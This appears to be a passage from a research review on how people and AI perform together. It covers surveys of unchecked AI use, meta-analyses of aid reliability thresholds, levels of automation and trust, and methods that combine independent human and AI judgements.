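Most unchecked AI output at work never reaches a court or a conference, so researchers ask people about it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks on which they had used generative AI. The workers reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in themselves.

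The survey can't establish the headline interpretation that confidence in AI makes people think less, because people may be confident in the AI on the tasks where it is usually right and needs less checking. Each person also gave both ratings, so people who like to describe themselves as careful sceptics could produce the pattern without behaving any differently.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

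The 66% is the share of people who reported using AI output without checking it, not the share of output that went unchecked. Someone who once pasted an unchecked summary into an email may give the same reply as someone who never checks anything. The 56% reflects only mistakes that people noticed and were willing to admit. People who don't check AI output will notice fewer mistakes, so the least careful users could report the fewest.

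People can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work even when they answer honestly. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and two times, depending on the wording. AI can save people a lot of time on tasks they would not otherwise have done, which raises their speed more than the value of their work.

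METR could compare few of these answers with actual work. It looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could examine, and it judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the developers who had felt faster while working more slowly may have made them more realistic, or just more cautious in their answers.

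## Pooled analyses of how well people and machines perform together

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of adviser on one task, often with fewer than 100 people. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such experiments, so it can estimate an average effect more precisely than a single study. It can also show whether results vary with features of the studies, such as the adviser's reliability. But studies whose advisers differ in reliability usually differ in other ways too, so a pattern across studies is weaker evidence about causes than a randomised experiment.

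The result of a meta-analysis also depends on what researchers compare. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give examples from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on two tasks where the AI was equally accurate.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

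With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone would have been four points more accurate than people using it. With the birds, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. A study that never tested the AI alone would count both as successes. Comparing people with and without the AI is enough if a person has to make the decision, for example for legal reasons. Someone who can choose between a person, the AI and the two together needs to compare the combination with whichever does better alone.

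### Where the 70% figure comes from

The widely repeated claim that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007). In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe Wickens and Dixon's method and redo the analysis. Rein and colleagues worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers.

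Wickens and Dixon collected experiments that compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. In all of them, people could see the information they needed to do the task themselves and knew from training or instructions that the aid could be wrong. Rein and colleagues count 16 such studies with 35 comparisons, although Wickens and Dixon mention 20 studies in their abstract.

Each comparison scored 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because a study had tested several levels of reliability. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

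This scoring ignores the size of an effect, so a large effect in a small study can score 0 while a small effect in a large study scores 1. Rein and colleagues instead used the standardised difference, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. They kept nine of the original studies, dropped others that lacked a suitable comparison or enough detail, and added three. Their line for the resulting 34 comparisons was

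standardised difference = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 34 comparisons were independent, when they came from only 12 studies. Reliability explained just 24% of the variation in the results.

There is also little evidence that unreliable aids make people perform worse. People did worse with the aid in nine of the 34 comparisons, and all nine came from two studies by the same research group on very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues note that the other ten studies alone would give no crossover point. Those ten include three comparisons with aids that were right 67% of the time. People did much better with the aid in two and about the same in the third.

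### Why the break-even point moves

An aid can't make people less accurate if they ignore it and lose no time or attention to it. The break-even reliability therefore depends on how people use the aid, as well as on how good it is. Suppose someone with unaided accuracy *p* disagrees with an aid of reliability *r*, and switches to its answer in a share *f* of these cases, no matter whether it is right. Their accuracy changes by

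*f* × (*r* − *p*)

For this person, the break-even reliability is simply their own accuracy, in line with the rule in the theory section.

People who can partly tell good advice from bad can benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are. If their errors are independent of the aid's, and they accept 40% of useful corrections and 20% of misleading advice, the aid improves their accuracy when its own accuracy exceeds *p* ÷ (2 − *p*), where *p* is their accuracy alone. That threshold is 54% for someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and 82% for someone who is right 90% of the time.

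A heavier workload can raise or lower the break-even point, because busy people are less accurate on their own but also have less attention for judging the advice. In the data from Rein and colleagues, all nine negative results came from tasks people did alongside a more important one, and none of the 22 comparisons on people's main or only task was negative. But the nine results came from just two studies, so something else about those studies could explain them.

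The type of error also matters. The experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, described in the section on alarms, included two alarms that were each right 60% of the time. The alarm that gave false alarms had standardised effects of −2.23 and −2.37 on two measures of performance, while the one that missed events had effects of −1.01 and +0.37. Under a single reliability threshold, these alarms would count as equally harmful.

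An alarm's reliability can depend on how researchers count its correct silences. Suppose an alarm makes 1,000 checks, catches nine of ten faults and gives nine false alarms. It is right 99% of the time if its 981 correct silences count, but only 47% of the time (9 out of 19) if they don't. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the aircraft tool. Its reliability was above their whole confidence interval when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unmarked, and below it when they counted none.

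### More automation helps until it fails

Designers can choose how much of a job a machine does. A medical system might only draw attention to abnormal symptoms, or it might also suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the drug. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and calculated how closely this order matched the order of people's scores. This correlation is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one. They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

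| | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation failed. People who do less of a job may lose track of what is happening and so find it harder to take over, but the evidence on awareness was mixed.

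The evidence that more automation reduces workload is weaker than Onnasch and colleagues report. They give a p-value of .056, but the same one-sided test on the 12 correlations in their table gives about .11. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

They also suggest that the trade-off becomes much steeper when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that included this change, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is very uncertain.

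Like Wickens and Dixon, Onnasch and colleagues worked with statistically significant differences rather than their sizes, so their correlations can't show how rare breakdowns must be before the routine benefits outweigh the harm. The correlations also concern how much a machine does, not how often it is wrong. Most of the breakdowns were total, so people noticed that they had to take over, whereas people often don't notice when a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

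### Robot performance and trust

Hancock and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of what makes people trust robots. The robot's characteristics, especially how well it performed, affected trust the most, and the environment had a smaller effect. In 2021, Hancock and colleagues updated the analysis with more studies and again found that characteristics of the robot, the person and the situation all affected trust.

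These meta-analyses support the view that people notice a robot's errors and trust it less because of them, but they don't show that people stop following its advice. In the home experiment by Salem and colleagues, for example, people trusted the faulty robot less but complied with its requests about as often.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

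People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

Choosing the better of people alone and AI alone after seeing the results sets the bar slightly too high, because chance partly decides which one looks better. The effect is small, about 0.06 standard deviations if researchers test 50 people, people are truly as good as the AI, and the AI's score is exact. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain why combinations fall short of the bar, because researchers would presumably prefer to publish successful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues did find signs of such a bias in the comparison with people alone, so the estimated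 benefit of 0.64 may be too large.

#### Which party was stronger

Results varied widely around this average. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Their two examples fit this idea. If people had followed the AI at random on the birds, their accuracy would have fallen, because the AI was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy instead rose from 81% to 90%, so they must have had some way of telling when the AI was right. Descriptions of the AI's accuracy, which some of them saw, may have helped. With the hotel reviews, people could have reached 69% by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements.

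However, the overall pattern could also arise if people across all the studies kept their own answers too often. Doing so does little harm when people are more accurate than the AI, but when the AI is more accurate, they lose much of the benefit of its advice. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who sometimes overruled an AI even when it rated a statement 95% likely to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone.

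#### Decisions and creative work

The results also differed by type of task, and this difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and machine did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, though this gain could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 comparisons.

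One possible reason is that creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea and leave routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

#### Newer AI systems

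Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI, and many only classified cases or predicted a number. The deficit may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract their results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. As in the earlier analysis, they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

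The second figure comes from only 171 of the comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the deficit to 0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems are probably well behind those of late 2026. The agents may also have made mistakes. A checking agent agreed with 83% of their decisions about which full papers to include, but it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

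People working with an accurate AI can do better than either would alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and by 24 with the stronger GPT-4o, and people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Both models are now old. GPT-4o was far more accurate than Llama when used without people, but the gap was much smaller when people used them. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers.

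#### Feedback

Poor results in these experiments may partly reflect how little chance people had to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answers during the task.

In comparisons where the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations when people received feedback, and worse by 0.31 when they did not. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice.

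This is a reason to run such experiments, but it doesn't prove that feedback works. None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback, and only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations. The gain of 0.30 is also uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48. In the later experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people received both feedback and explanations but became no more accurate.

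### Combining judgements made independently

In a separate study, *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a method that gives people no advice, so they don't have to decide when to follow it. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also sees no advice, decides. On a yes-or-no question, this is a majority vote of two people and one AI.

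The researchers simulated this method with data from ten existing experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrests. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had worked alone, and compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. The combined answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average.

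#### How people responded to right and wrong advice

To find out why, Berger and colleagues estimated how often people accepted advice that contradicted their own answer. In six of the datasets, the same people had answered with and without advice, so the researchers could count how often each person switched, separately for right and wrong advice, as in the two-step design.

In the other four datasets, different people had worked with and without advice, so nobody's change of mind was visible. For each case, the researchers divided the change in the group's answers by the largest change that was possible:

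acceptance = (share disagreeing with the AI without advice − share disagreeing with advice) ÷ share disagreeing without advice

If 40% of people disagree with the AI when working alone and 25% disagree after seeing its advice, acceptance is 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. If disagreement rose after people saw the advice, the researchers set acceptance to zero.

They also set it to zero when everyone working alone had already agreed with the AI. Such a case provides no evidence about acceptance, and averaging it with the previous case would halve the estimate to about 19%. Unanimous agreement is most likely on easy questions that the AI gets right, so this rule may make people look more reluctant to accept correct advice than they are.

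Across the ten datasets, people switched to correct advice in 34% of disagreements and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where the advice was wrong. In the independent method, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

The independent method was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. Its overall advantage therefore came from making more use of the AI's right answers. If these differences stayed the same, the independent method would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. Giving people advice worked better if their main job is to catch the AI's errors.

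#### When a vote beats the AI alone

Berger and colleagues also give formulas for both methods, assuming that all errors are independent. Let *p* be each person's accuracy, *r* the AI's reliability, *H* the share of useful corrections people accept and *F* the share of misleading advice they accept. The accuracy of a person with advice is

*pr* + *p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*rH*

and the accuracy of independent answers is

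*pr* + *p*²(1 − *r*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*r*

The table applies these to an AI that is right 80% of the time, with *H* at 34% and *F* at 20%, as in the pooled data.

| Each person alone | Person with advice | Independent answers | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 70% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 80% | 82% | 90% | 80% |

Independent answers beat advice in every row of the table, but they beat the AI alone only if each person is right more than two-thirds of the time. If people are less accurate than that, they too often outvote the AI when it is right. The ten datasets showed smaller gains than the table, partly because people tend to find the same cases hard. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right less than half the time.

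Combining human and AI judgments works best when people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, for this reason, adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved their results. The study used written cases rather than real patients.

The best remedy also depends on what people are doing wrong. On one set of hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following the AI more often would have closed the gap between the two methods. On a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People would have had to get much better at spotting when the AI was right, since following it more often wouldn't have helped.

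Part of the advantage of independent answers comes from extra work. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised people worked alone. A fairer test would also give advised people a colleague to consult when they disagree with the AI. The simulation also can't show whether people would take less care over their own answers if they knew that someone else would settle disagreements.
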